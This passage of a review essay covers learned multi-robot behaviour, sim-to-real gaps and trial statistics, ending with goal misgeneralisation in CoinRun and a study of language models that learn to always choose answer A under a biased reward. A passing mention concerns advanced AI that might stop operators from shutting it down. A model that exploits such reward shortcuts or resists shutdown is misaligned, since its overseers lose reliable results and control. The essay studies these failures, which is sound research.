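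The reward explicitly included collision avoidance. A drone lost 5 points for each collision, and up to 10 points a second while it was less than two drone widths from a neighbour. It lost only one point a second for being a metre from its goal.

The policies flew up to eight small Crazyflie drones without further training. A motion capture system supplied positions 100 times a second, and a network of only about 1,000 parameters ran on each drone. Two teams of four swapped places, reaching 4 metres per second. A conventional collision-avoidance method reached 1 metre per second on the same task and kept the drones mostly in one horizontal plane, whereas the learned policies also used the space above and below. The simulator did not model downwash, but the real drones recovered from the disturbances it caused.

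Larger swarms flew only in simulation. Policies trained on eight drones led to 8.6 collisions per drone per minute in a swarm of 128. Additional training at the new size reduced this to 1.4.

The study also includes a task called evader pursuit, in which the evader was a goal that moved along a preset or randomly drawn curve and didn't react to the drones. In simulation, the drones chased a fast version at over 7 metres per second. On hardware, four drones stayed together while following a moving goal, but they all had the same target and a penalty for getting too close to one another.

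### Carrying a load together

Drones that carry a shared load affect one another, because each one's pull on its cable moves the load and therefore all the others. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025) had three 600-gram drones carry a 1.4-kilogram basket on cables one metre long. Each drone observed only its own motion, the basket's position and orientation, the target and a label identifying which of the three drones it was, with no information about its partners. All three received the same reward, mainly for bringing the basket to the target position and orientation.

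On a move of two metres with a change of angle, the basket took 8.4 seconds to settle at its target under the learned policy, and 6.8 seconds under a conventional controller that planned for the whole team at once. But the learned policy needed only 6 milliseconds of computing time on a small onboard computer, compared with 78 for the conventional controller, and this time doesn't increase with the size of the team.

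The researchers also tested the drones with a different kind of partner by replacing one drone's policy with a conventional controller in flight. They ordered that drone to move 0.7 metres outwards, then 0.3 metres inwards, and the other two compensated and held the basket near its target. Next, the researchers switched that drone off, and it hung beneath the basket as dead weight. The remaining two could still move the basket and turn it by 180 degrees, but they could no longer control its tilt about the line between their cables.

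For comparison, the team had trained a policy that also observed the other drones. It learned the task equally well but handled the replaced partner much worse, with an average angle error of 30 degrees instead of 9. After a partner failed, this policy made the system swing violently. The extra information had made it dependent on its partners behaving as they had in training.

Zeng and colleagues describe the drones as communicating implicitly through the load. A more cautious description is that each drone corrects errors in the basket's position, whatever their cause, and would presumably respond to a gust of wind much as it does to a partner's pull. This explains why the team tolerates unfamiliar partners so well, but it also makes the result weaker evidence that drones can learn to take one another into account.

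By contrast, *CrazyMARL* (Lorentz, Wahba and colleagues, 2025) gave each drone its teammates' positions. Two real Crazyflies, which can produce only 1.4 times the thrust needed to hover, carried a 10-gram load in wind averaging 3.5 metres per second. They took off with slack cables and recovered when someone disturbed them. Motion capture located the load and the drones. The reward included penalties for collisions and points for keeping a safe distance.

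In simulated tests from difficult starting positions, two drones brought the load under control in 81% of trials and three did so in 60%. With six, most trials ended early. Lorentz and colleagues suspect the problem is the fixed order in which the network receives its teammates' positions. If two teammates swap places in the list, the input changes even though the physical situation is the same.

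Results from the other teams support this suspicion. Batra and colleagues found that a network with a fixed list of neighbours failed to avoid collisions in most scenarios, and the league drones in Zurich did badly when a fixed list replaced the component that treats all rivals alike. So a strategy that works between two robots may fail in a larger group because of how the network receives its observations, even if the strategy would still work.

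### Taking turns at a narrow gate

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, tried to make coordination between robots less sensitive to errors in the simulated physics. Their policy chooses from a short list of movements, such as 20 centimetres forward or a small left turn, instead of commanding the motors. A conventional controller on each vehicle then corrects its motion until it matches the chosen movement. Each vehicle also reports when it is ready for its next movement, and once both are ready, one of them signals both to start.

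The reasoning behind this can be written as a bound. Suppose the same movement from the same starting point leaves the real and simulated vehicles at most $\epsilon$ apart on average, and the expected reward $V$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. Then

$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}| \leq \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the fraction is $99L$, so a small error in each movement can add up to a large loss over a task. A controller that reduces $\epsilon$ reduces the possible loss in proportion, without anyone having to find out which part of the physics was wrong.

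Two real ground vehicles performed four tasks, ten times each. They located themselves by motion capture and detected their surroundings with laser scanners. In one task, both had to pass through a gap wide enough for only one. They succeeded in nine of ten runs and ran out of time in the other. The reward had a penalty for getting too close and a bonus for the team's success, but no term for giving way.

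Policies trained with domain randomisation, or with either of two methods that adapt during operation, succeeded in only four of ten runs. Most of their failures were timeouts, which may have had little to do with coordination. With domain randomisation, the real vehicle moved only 13.4 centimetres per step when commanded to move 20, but the step limit was the same as in simulation, so the vehicle could run out of time even if it gave way perfectly.

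The ready signal would also be useless in a race or a hunt, because an opponent has no reason to wait for it. Even between partners, waiting made the tasks take longer. The method suits robots that cooperate, move slowly and can stop safely between movements.

### Soccer between two small robots

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best-controlled evidence that a real robot takes account of an opponent. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained 51-centimetre-tall humanoid robots to play one-against-one soccer on a 5 by 4 metre pitch. They first trained one policy to get up from the ground and another to score, then combined the two skills in a single policy that trained by self-play against earlier versions of itself. Fourteen motion capture cameras tracked both robots and the ball.

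In one test on the real pitch, the researchers placed a stationary opponent halfway between the robot and the ball. The robot walked around it in all ten trials and scored in nine. In 14 control trials with the opponent off to one side, the robot walked straight to the ball and scored in 13. Only the opponent's position changed, so that must have caused the detour. But the opponent never moved, and the reward penalised interfering with it, which gave the robot a direct incentive to keep clear.

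A second test, run only in simulation, examined defence. The opponent stood still with the ball, and in ten trials the robot first walked to the line between the ball and its own goal, where it could block a shot. When the opponent was away from the ball, the robot went directly to the ball. The reward penalised conceding goals but didn't prescribe the blocking position, so the behaviour was emergent. The researchers also saw real robots block shots and stay between an attacker and the goal during matches, but they report these only as examples, without counts.

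Ordinary skills were somewhat less reliable on hardware than in simulation. When the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 35 of 50 simulated attempts and 29 of 50 real ones. The real robots' hip joints worked loose, and their behaviour depended so much on battery charge that they could play for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time.

The researchers also mention preliminary experiments with two players on each side. A player stayed away from the ball if its teammate was closer, which the researchers describe as a simple division of labour. The players also became less agile.

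In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) removed the external tracking. Their policy used images from the robot's own camera, reduced to 40 by 30 pixels, and had a memory to keep track of things that had moved out of view. The real robot learned to turn its head to follow the ball, although no reward term covered where it looked.

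Scoring rates fell more in the move from simulation to real robots than they had with motion capture. With a stationary opponent on the pitch, the camera policy scored in 86% of simulated attempts and 8 of 20 real ones (40%), while a policy given exact positions fell from 82% to 58%. The researchers' examples of scrambles for the ball and blocked shots come from simulation, and even there the policy's internal estimate of the opponent's position was less accurate than its estimate of the ball's. *DAVIS* (2026) also avoids external tracking by using a depth camera on a humanoid's head, but it focuses on contact with the ball.

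### Sorting the behaviours by evidence

None of these studies shows a strategy working on real robots that use only their own sensors and face moving partners or opponents they did not train with. That would be the most convincing result for use outside a laboratory. The table groups the behaviours by the strongest evidence for them.

| Evidence | Behaviour | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware with external tracking and an unfamiliar partner or opponent | Racing near a human pilot | Geles and colleagues: nine races with one pilot, one contact with the pilot's drone |
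| | Compensating for a partner that changes behaviour or fails | Zeng and colleagues: three drones on one load, no information about partners |
| Hardware with external tracking and familiar or stationary agents | Overtaking | Geles and colleagues: several real cases, one analysed in detail |
| | Blocking a rival at a gate | Pasumarti and colleagues: one illustrated manoeuvre |
| | Taking turns at a narrow gap | Liu and colleagues: nine of ten runs, with synchronised movements |
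| | Flying through another team | Batra and colleagues: up to eight drones, with avoidance in the reward |
| | Steadying a shared load in wind | Lorentz and colleagues: two drones, with safe spacing in the reward |
| | Walking around an opponent | Haarnoja and colleagues: ten of ten trials, opponent stationary |
| | Blocking a shot | Haarnoja and colleagues: examples from real matches, controlled test only in simulation |
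| Simulation only | Racing with more than four drones | Geles and colleagues: 56% completion with eight |
| | Flying in swarms of up to 128 | Batra and colleagues: 1.4 collisions per drone per minute at the largest size |
| | Scrambling for the ball or blocking by camera alone | Tirumala and colleagues: illustrated cases |

The behaviours tested most on real machines tend to be those that were rewarded most directly, such as keeping clear of other robots. Blocking a rival is a better example of an unprogrammed strategy, but there is much less evidence for it from real machines. External tracking probably matters more for blocking than for flying through gates, because a drone that loses sight of a fixed gate can find it again from a map, while a rival that leaves the camera's view may have moved by the time it reappears.

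Hunting is missing from the table because none of the hardware tests included prey that tried to escape. The closest was the moving goal that four of the swarm drones followed, but a policy can learn how such a target moves without learning to counter attempts to escape.

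## Measuring the gap, and how many trials it takes

Many of the hardware results described so far rest on three, five or ten runs, and each team chose its own measure of success. A few good runs may be luck, and a policy can match its simulation closely on one measure but miss badly on another.

### One manoeuvre, two verdicts

Da and colleagues' definition of the sim-to-real gap works with any performance measure, so the size of the gap depends on which measure a team chooses.

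In *ASTER*, Cao, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a policy to fly a 315-gram drone in vertical loops with a 35-gram weight hanging from it on a 40-centimetre cable. At the top of the loop the drone is upside down, and the weight must not fall into the propellers. Training took 25 minutes in 8,192 parallel simulations. The policy then flew a real drone, tracked by motion capture, with no further training.

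| Manoeuvre | Measure | Simulated | Real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | Top speed | 3.83 m/s | 4.01 m/s | +5% |
| Single loop | Time | 0.98 s | 1.34 s | +37% |
| Double loop | Top speed | 7.05 m/s | 6.63 m/s | −6% |
| Double loop | Time | 2.87 s | 3.14 s | +9% |

The real drone took more than a third longer than the simulated one to fly the single loop, although Cao and colleagues call the differences in time slight and emphasise that top speeds were within 6% of simulation. Top speed is measured at a single instant, so a drone can match it and still lose time elsewhere in the manoeuvre by entering the loop slowly or flying a wider arc.

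Cao and colleagues also write that the discrepancies shrink from one loop to two. The errors in time did shrink, but the error in top speed grew from 0.18 to 0.42 metres per second. Because that error also changed sign, averaging the two percentage errors would give a gap of less than 1%. Anyone averaging gaps over several tasks should therefore use their absolute values. The paper gives a single figure for each entry and doesn't report the number of flights, so the ordinary variation between flights is unknown.

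In the Zurich races, too, the size of the gap depends on the measure. Geles and colleagues report 90.87% race completion on hardware in races between four drones, very close to the simulated figure. In three such races, twelve drones have 21 gates each to pass, which makes 252 gate passages, and 90.87% of 252 is 229. One drone can miss at most 21 gates, so the 23 missed passages must come from at least two drones. That means at most ten of the twelve drones, or 83%, finished. Whether the gap is still near zero on that measure depends on how many drones finished in simulation.

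Aljalbout and colleagues warn that two policies with the same success rate can fail in different ways, some much more serious than others. The measure also has to test the specific behaviour that is claimed to transfer. A drone could match its simulated lap times without ever blocking a rival. To show that blocking transferred, a team would have to count how often a rival tries to pass and how often the leader stops it, both in simulation and in real races.

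Replaying a real flight's commands in the simulator, which helps to locate a simulator error, also gives a measure of its size. Aljalbout and colleagues define the offline replay error as

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The replay needs no new flights, but it tends to exaggerate the consequences of an error because the policy can't correct its course. If the simulated acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.5 metres per second squared, the paths are 25 centimetres apart after one second and 4 metres apart after four. In a real flight, the policy would notice the drift and steer against it.

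### Rank inversion

Researchers often care more about how two methods rank than about the size of the gap. Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, call it rank inversion when one method beats another in simulation but loses to it on robots.

Whether this happens depends on the difference between the two gaps. Since a real score is the simulated score minus the gap,

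$$\psi_{\text{real}}(A) - \psi_{\text{real}}(B) = \big[\psi_{\text{sim}}(A) - \psi_{\text{sim}}(B)\big] - \big[G(A) - G(B)\big].$$

If policy A beats policy B in simulation, the order reverses on the real machine when A's gap (simulated minus real success) exceeds B's by more than A's lead. For example, if A scores 80% and B 78% in simulation, gaps of 3 points for A and −1 for B give real scores of 77% and 79%. Large gaps don't change the order if they are about equal. In *DREAM* (2026), which compared robot-arm policies on two tasks, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, yet the comparison between policies held.

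### The robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how often simulation ranks navigation policies in the wrong order. They tested nine policies for steering a wheeled robot to a given point, which differed in their input (colour images, depth measurements, or depth estimated from colour images) and in their simulator settings during training. The researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory, scanned it to build a virtual copy, and ran every policy over the same routes in both. The real runs, 45 per policy, took 40.5 hours of robot time in total.

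Their main score was zero for a failed run. For a successful one, it was the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path the robot took, so a perfect run scored 1. They then calculated the correlation between the simulated scores $x_i$ and the real scores $y_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

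The bars denote averages over the policies. A value of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means the simulated score barely helps predict the real one.

With the settings of a public navigation contest from 2019, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.60 for the path score and only 0.18 for the success rate. Almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely. When the policies were ranked by path score, nine of the 36 pairs changed order between simulation and the robot.

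One cause was a simulator exploit. A simulated robot that hit an obstacle slid along it instead of stopping. This rule is common in game software because it makes steering smoother for human players. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even when that line passed through the obstacle. The policies learned to push into walls and slip around corners, and some of their recorded paths were shorter than the shortest possible one. On the real robot, bump sensors force a stop at the first contact.

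Two policies that used estimated depth illustrate a rank inversion. The table gives their path scores.

| How the policy trained | Simulated, sliding on | Real | Simulated, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding, without motion errors | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Without sliding, with motion errors | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

With sliding on, the first policy led by 0.05 in simulation. Its gap was 0.13 larger than the other policy's (0.22 against 0.09), so it trailed by 0.08 on the robot. Switching off sliding in the simulated test made the simulated ranking match the robot's, without retraining either policy.

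Kadian and colleagues tried sliding on and off with eleven levels of random motion error. The best of these 22 combinations had no sliding and no motion error. Real robots do make motion errors, so the researchers suspect that their model of those errors was wrong. The best combination raised the correlations to 0.875 for the path score and 0.844 for success, and reduced the reversals from nine to five. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same nine policies to choose the settings and to test them.

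A count of reversals treats a mistake between two nearly equal policies like a mistake between a good one and a bad one. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes a measure that weights them, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy $i$, let $R(i)$ be the set of policies whose order relative to $i$ is wrong in simulation. Then

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{j \in R(i)} \left|y_i - y_j\right|,$$

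where a policy with no reversals contributes zero. Applied to the path scores that Kadian and colleagues published, it falls from about 0.11 with the contest settings to about 0.04 with the improved ones.

### A second simulator in place of the robot

Kadian and colleagues needed a week of robot time to find out which simulated scores to trust. Ligot and Birattari looked for a way to get some of this information without robots. In their 2018 experiments, they developed controllers for groups of robots in one simulator and ran them in another, which they called a pseudo-reality. Scores dropped and ranks reversed, much as they do on hardware. These effects can therefore occur without the real world's greater complexity, because a controller that fits one simulator too closely can fail in any other.

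Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, tested the idea on 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 45 missions for small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Eighteen design methods had produced the controllers, all with the same simulator, and the earlier studies had run them on real robots. Ligot and Birattari ran them again in that simulator and in an altered version with different sensor and motor noise. They then checked which simulator better predicted the controller that did better on the real robots in each of 43,520 pairs.

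The original simulator correctly predicted the winner in 47% of the pairs and the altered one in 54%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most controllers had only one run on real robots, so the real results were partly luck, and even a perfect simulator could not have predicted every winner.

The altered simulator was more useful for comparing different kinds of controller. For pairs of different kinds, such as an evolved neural network and a program assembled from ready-made modules, it ranked 67% correctly, against 51% for the original. Evolved networks tended to do well in the simulator they came from and badly on robots. The original simulator's typical error in predicting their scores was about five times the real score, while the altered simulator's was about equal to the real score. For pairs of the same kind, both simulators ranked fewer than half correctly.

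Ligot and Birattari also tested whether the altered simulator gave better predictions simply because it was more realistic. They designed 80 new controllers, half in each simulator, and ran them on 20 real robots. The evolved networks lost 81% of their simulated performance if they came from the original simulator and 86% if they came from the altered one. The modular programs lost 29% and 25%, respectively. The altered simulator was therefore no better for designing controllers. It had given better predictions because the earlier controllers had not adapted to it.

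### How well newer simulators predict

Recent studies of how well simulation predicts real performance mostly concern robot arms. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policies attempted nine tabletop tasks with changes to the lighting, layout, wording or objects, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts. The study measured agreement between simulated and real results by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 for random ones. The three simulators averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70.

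The averages hide large differences. One simulator ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real-world ranking when the lighting and image quality changed. Five policies are also very few for a ranking. Of their 120 possible orders, 14, or about one in nine, have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the true order. The best simulator's average rose from 0.70 to 0.88 after the policies trained briefly on data from it, though according to the study, too much of this training hides how well a policy copes with change.

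Developers of simulators sometimes report much higher figures. *WorldComposer* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success, calculated over four types of policy at several levels of difficulty. Combining levels can produce a high correlation even when the simulated scores don't show which policy is better. Suppose that in simulation policy A scores 90% on an easy task and 30% on a hard one, while policy B scores 80% and 20%. On the robot the scores are swapped, so A gets 80% and 20% and B gets 90% and 30%. The correlation over all four points is 0.95, although the simulation ranks the policies in the wrong order at both levels. *WorldComposer* also reports that policy rankings were preserved, which is more relevant for choosing between policies.

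Part of the disagreement between simulation and reality comes from testing too little. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) attributes some of its mismatches to running only 16 to 27 episodes for each saved policy. A policy that succeeds half the time can easily score anywhere from 30% to 70% in 20 episodes. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the physics engine with a neural network that generates the next camera image after each action, and compared its ranking of eight policies with a leaderboard based on real robots. The correlation rose with the number of trials, which the study credits to the wider range of tasks and surroundings they covered.

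None of these tests includes an opponent. In a race, the result depends on how well both policies transfer, so a simulator that ranks single-robot policies correctly may still predict the wrong winner.

### What three races can establish

On the complex track, Pasumarti and colleagues' sparse competitive policy beat the dense solo policy in 84% of simulated races and in two of three real ones. Three races are too few to estimate its true win rate on hardware reliably.

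A confidence interval shows how little. Suppose that the drone wins each race with the same probability $p$, and that no race affects another. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, leaves out every value of $p$ for which a result at least this high, or at least this low, would have a probability below 2.5%. For two wins in three races, the lower end is the solution of

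$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.025,$$

which is about 0.09. The upper end comes from $1 - p^3 = 0.025$ and is about 0.99. The result is therefore compatible with a drone that wins one race in eleven and with one that almost never loses.

For $n$ wins in $n$ races, the exact 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from $0.025^{1/n}$ to 100%. Its lower end is 29% for three races, 48% for five and 93% for fifty.

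| Result | Observed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pasumarti and colleagues: real wins on the complex track, 2 of 3 | 67% | 9–99% |
| Pasumarti and colleagues: simulated wins on the same track, 42 of 50 | 84% | 71–93% |
| Pasumarti and colleagues: simulated wins on the figure-eight, 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Geles and colleagues: drone finishes against one human, 5 of 5 | 100% | 48–100% |
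| Geles and colleagues: drone finishes when flying alone, 13 of 13 | 100% | 75–100% |

The difference between 84% and 67% is 17 points, but the uncertainty in the real races alone means the true gap could be anywhere from −15 to 75 points. More simulated races would hardly narrow this range, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the real ones.

A perfect record has to reach six wins before the interval excludes even odds, so three races could not have shown that one policy was better than another. Longer series can also be inconclusive. Swift won 15 of its 25 races against human champions, which gives an interval of 39% to 79% if the three opponents are treated as one. The ground vehicles that took turns at a narrow gap succeeded in nine of ten runs, compared with four of ten for the policies trained with domain randomisation. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at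 least this large, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time.

Reliability takes the most trials to establish. A drone needs 36 flights without a crash before the lower end of the interval passes 90%, and 368 before it passes 99%. For comparing two methods with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a common approximation for the number of trials needed with each is

$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

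Telling a method that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 60% takes about 80 trials of each, and telling 90% from 80% takes about 200 of each. These numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Measurements such as times and speeds need fewer flights than wins and losses, because each flight provides more information. If three real loops had taken 1.30, 1.34 and 1.38 seconds, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 1.24 to 1.44 seconds, assuming the times follow a bell curve. The simulated time of 0.98 seconds is well below that range, so three flights would be enough to establish a gap. A team that can make only a few flights could measure how far a rival has to swerve or how much time it loses, as well as who wins.

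### Twelve flights from three races

The 12 flights in Zurich's four-drone races came from only three races, so they are not 12 independent observations. Drones in the same race affect one another, and a collision can end two flights at once. All four drones also start together, share the same air and rely on the same motion capture system.

Statisticians often correct for such groups with the formula

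$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of flights, $m$ is the number in each race and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a race. If the drones in a race had nothing to do with one another, $\rho$ would be 0 and the 12 flights would count in full. If they always succeeded or failed together, $\rho$ would be 1 and there would be only three observations. A correlation of 0.5 gives 4.8.

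The correlation could even be negative, since a drone that crashes early leaves more room for the others. Three races are too few to estimate it, so treating each race as one trial is safest. At least two drones failed to finish, so at most two of the three races ended with all four drones still flying. The interval for two of three is again 9% to 99%.

The four races of three drones against Schaepper have the same problem. The 12 drone flights reached 91.67% completion, missing 21 gates in all. Two drones collided in one race, and if both dropped out halfway through, that would account for all 21 missed gates. The shortfall may therefore reflect one accident rather than a failure rate per drone.

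### Trials and training seeds

Flying one trained policy many times shows how reliable that policy is, but not whether the same method would produce an equally good policy again, because training also depends on chance. A different seed gives the network different starting values and early experiences, and it may learn another strategy.

If a team trains $S$ policies and tests each one $n$ times, the uncertainty in the average score is

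$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2}{S\,n}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread between policies from different seeds and $\sigma_{\text{trial}}$ is the spread between trials of one policy. Suppose policies from different seeds vary by 10 percentage points around an average success rate of 80%. A single trial scores either 0 or 100, which makes $\sigma_{\text{trial}}$ about 40 points. Testing one policy 1,000 times leaves a standard error of 10.1 points. Testing ten policies ten times each leaves 5.1 points, with a tenth of the trials.

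In *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, each design method ran ten times, and each of the ten resulting controllers was tested ten times in the original simulator and ten times in an altered one. The repeated runs let a reader distinguish a method that always produces mediocre controllers from one that produces a few excellent controllers and several useless ones.

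The drone studies have many more trials than trained policies. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 simulated races, but with only four saved networks for each training method. The races measure those networks very precisely but can't make up for having so few of them. If some of the four came from the same training run, they would also be more alike than networks from separate runs. Pasumarti and colleagues trained with three seeds and report that all three runs produced very competitive policies, but their evidence is reward curves from training, not races for each seed.

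The same limit applies to claims about emergence. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents went through their strategies in the same order in three runs with different seeds. Three out of three gives a lower bound of 29% on how often that order appears, so the sequence is repeatable but could still fail to appear in many other runs.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times with the same settings and different seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the two averages looked like the results of different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) recommended reporting confidence intervals and the whole distribution of scores. It also proposed the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest.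 This mean is less sensitive to one lucky run, but it is a poor summary for real drones because the discarded worst quarter may contain all the crashes. The newer studies of robot arms also check whether the resulting ranking holds on hardware, which neither paper did.

### The best run, the weakest baseline and the chosen video

Researchers can make a method look better than it is by reporting only its best run. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. With a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds, reporting the best of ten adds about 15 points on average.

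Pasumarti and colleagues trained two networks against each other and kept the one with the higher total reward in training. When they trained a policy alone, they had no second network to choose from. Choosing the better network may have given the competitive policies only a small advantage, since reward in training is an imperfect guide to winning races later. A team that wants one good drone has good reason to choose its best network, but it should then test that network in new trials and describe the result as the performance of a selected policy. A claim about the training method should take all the trained networks into account.

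Best times involve the same kind of selection. In the races of three drones against Schaepper, the drones had 12 attempts and he had four. The side with more attempts has more chances of an unusually fast one, so its best time would tend to be faster even if the pilots were equally good. It would be fairer to report the median over all flights and the share that finished.

Baselines, the older methods that researchers compare with their own, are often the weak point of a comparison. Someone who tries 20 settings for a new method and two for the baseline will tend to find a better setting for the new one, even if the methods are equally good. If the settings change the score by about 5 points either way, the new method will come out 6.5 points ahead on average. Pasumarti and colleagues say that they tuned all their baselines carefully, but they don't say how many settings they tried for each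 method. Trying the same number for every method, and reporting that number, would let readers judge whether the comparison was fair.

Videos are the most selective form of evidence, and claims about emergent strategies often depend on them. If a drone blocks its rival by accident in 5% of races, a team that films 60 races has a 95% chance of recording at least one block. A clip can show that a manoeuvre is possible on real hardware, but not that the policy tends to perform it. To judge whether it does, viewers need the number of races and opportunities behind the clip, and preferably footage of every flight or of a random sample.

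Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. Before the first flight, a team can write down its measure, the number of races, the rule for choosing the policy, and how it will count draws and aborted flights. Atif and Atif did something similar for their measures of coordination. Fixing the number of races in advance matters because a team that stops as soon as it is ahead will report too many wins.

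## What a result from a simple testbed supports

Enough trials in a testbed, a deliberately simple world for studying learning, can establish that a strategy works reliably in that world, but the claims in reports are usually broader. "Drones learn to block" may mean that some drones blocked once, that competition made them block, or that drones in general will block. A testbed supports some of these claims much better than others.

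| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a simple testbed supplies |
|---|---|---|
| This behaviour can occur | One well-documented case, with errors ruled out | All of it, for that world |
| This factor causes it | Repeated runs in which only that factor changes | All of it, for that world |
| This method is better | A fair comparison under the conditions of use | A ranking that may change elsewhere |
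| It is common | A count of cases and opportunities in a representative sample | Very little, because designers choose the world |
| It will occur elsewhere | A test there, or a known cause that is also present there | A prediction to test |

### The agent that ran past the coin

Showing that something is possible can be enough to overturn an assumption. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generates new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few levels. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to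 the end of the level.

An agent that runs past the coin shows goal misgeneralisation, which means it keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. This differs from exploiting a reward loophole, because the agent earns nothing by running past the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent couldn't learn from the reward which goal was intended.

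The researchers interpreted the agent's behaviour as "go right", but in training the coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall instead. To test this, they made the end wall permeable, and the agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The critic, the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest predictions just before the wall, so it and the network that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin. The trained agents missed the coin less often than the researchers calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible, so they weren't ignoring it completely.

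The experiment showed that an agent can fail to learn the intended goal even with a correct reward and varied levels. It also identified the coin's fixed position during training as a cause, because the failure became much rarer when that position was random in just 2% of training levels. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent then found them anywhere in the level.

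CoinRun doesn't show how often ordinary training leaves such an ambiguity, or how a more capable system would resolve it. Langosco and colleagues discuss advanced AI that might prevent its operators from shutting it down, but no agent in their games could do that.

### What a small world makes possible

The researchers changed only the coin's position, so they could attribute the failure to that change. With a real robot, moving the target may also change the light, the sensor errors and the floor under the robot's wheels.

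A small world lets researchers calculate what they could only guess at elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues used a grid world with few enough squares to list every possible goal, and compared two explanations of an agent's path, that it was pursuing some goal or that it was following an unoptimised rule. The probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers concede that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

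Simple worlds also take little enough computing that researchers can run many trials and search for regularities. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second object. They offered every agent each of 276 pairs of objects 100 times, for nearly three million episodes in total. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which one it preferred in 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Features of the first object kept some of their value to the agents after training on the second, so testing an agent only on its latest task would miss part of what it had learned.

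Three million simulated trials, more than anyone could run on hardware, don't establish that a pattern found in one maze holds in another. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced choices more than colour. In earlier work by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose by colour 89% of the time when offered a yellow gem and a red line. The tasks and networks differed, so each result may be right for its own setting.

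### Language models with an ambiguous reward

Researchers have since given language models the same kind of ambiguous reward. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice arithmetic problems in which the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn full reward either by doing the arithmetic or by always choosing A. They trained other copies on the same questions with the options shuffled.

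On 135 new questions with shuffled options, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had the biased training chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. Its counterpart trained on shuffled options got 67% right. The failure therefore occurs in some language models too, but larger models from the same family (Qwen2.5) kept most of their accuracy under the same biased training. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the much larger ones now in use.

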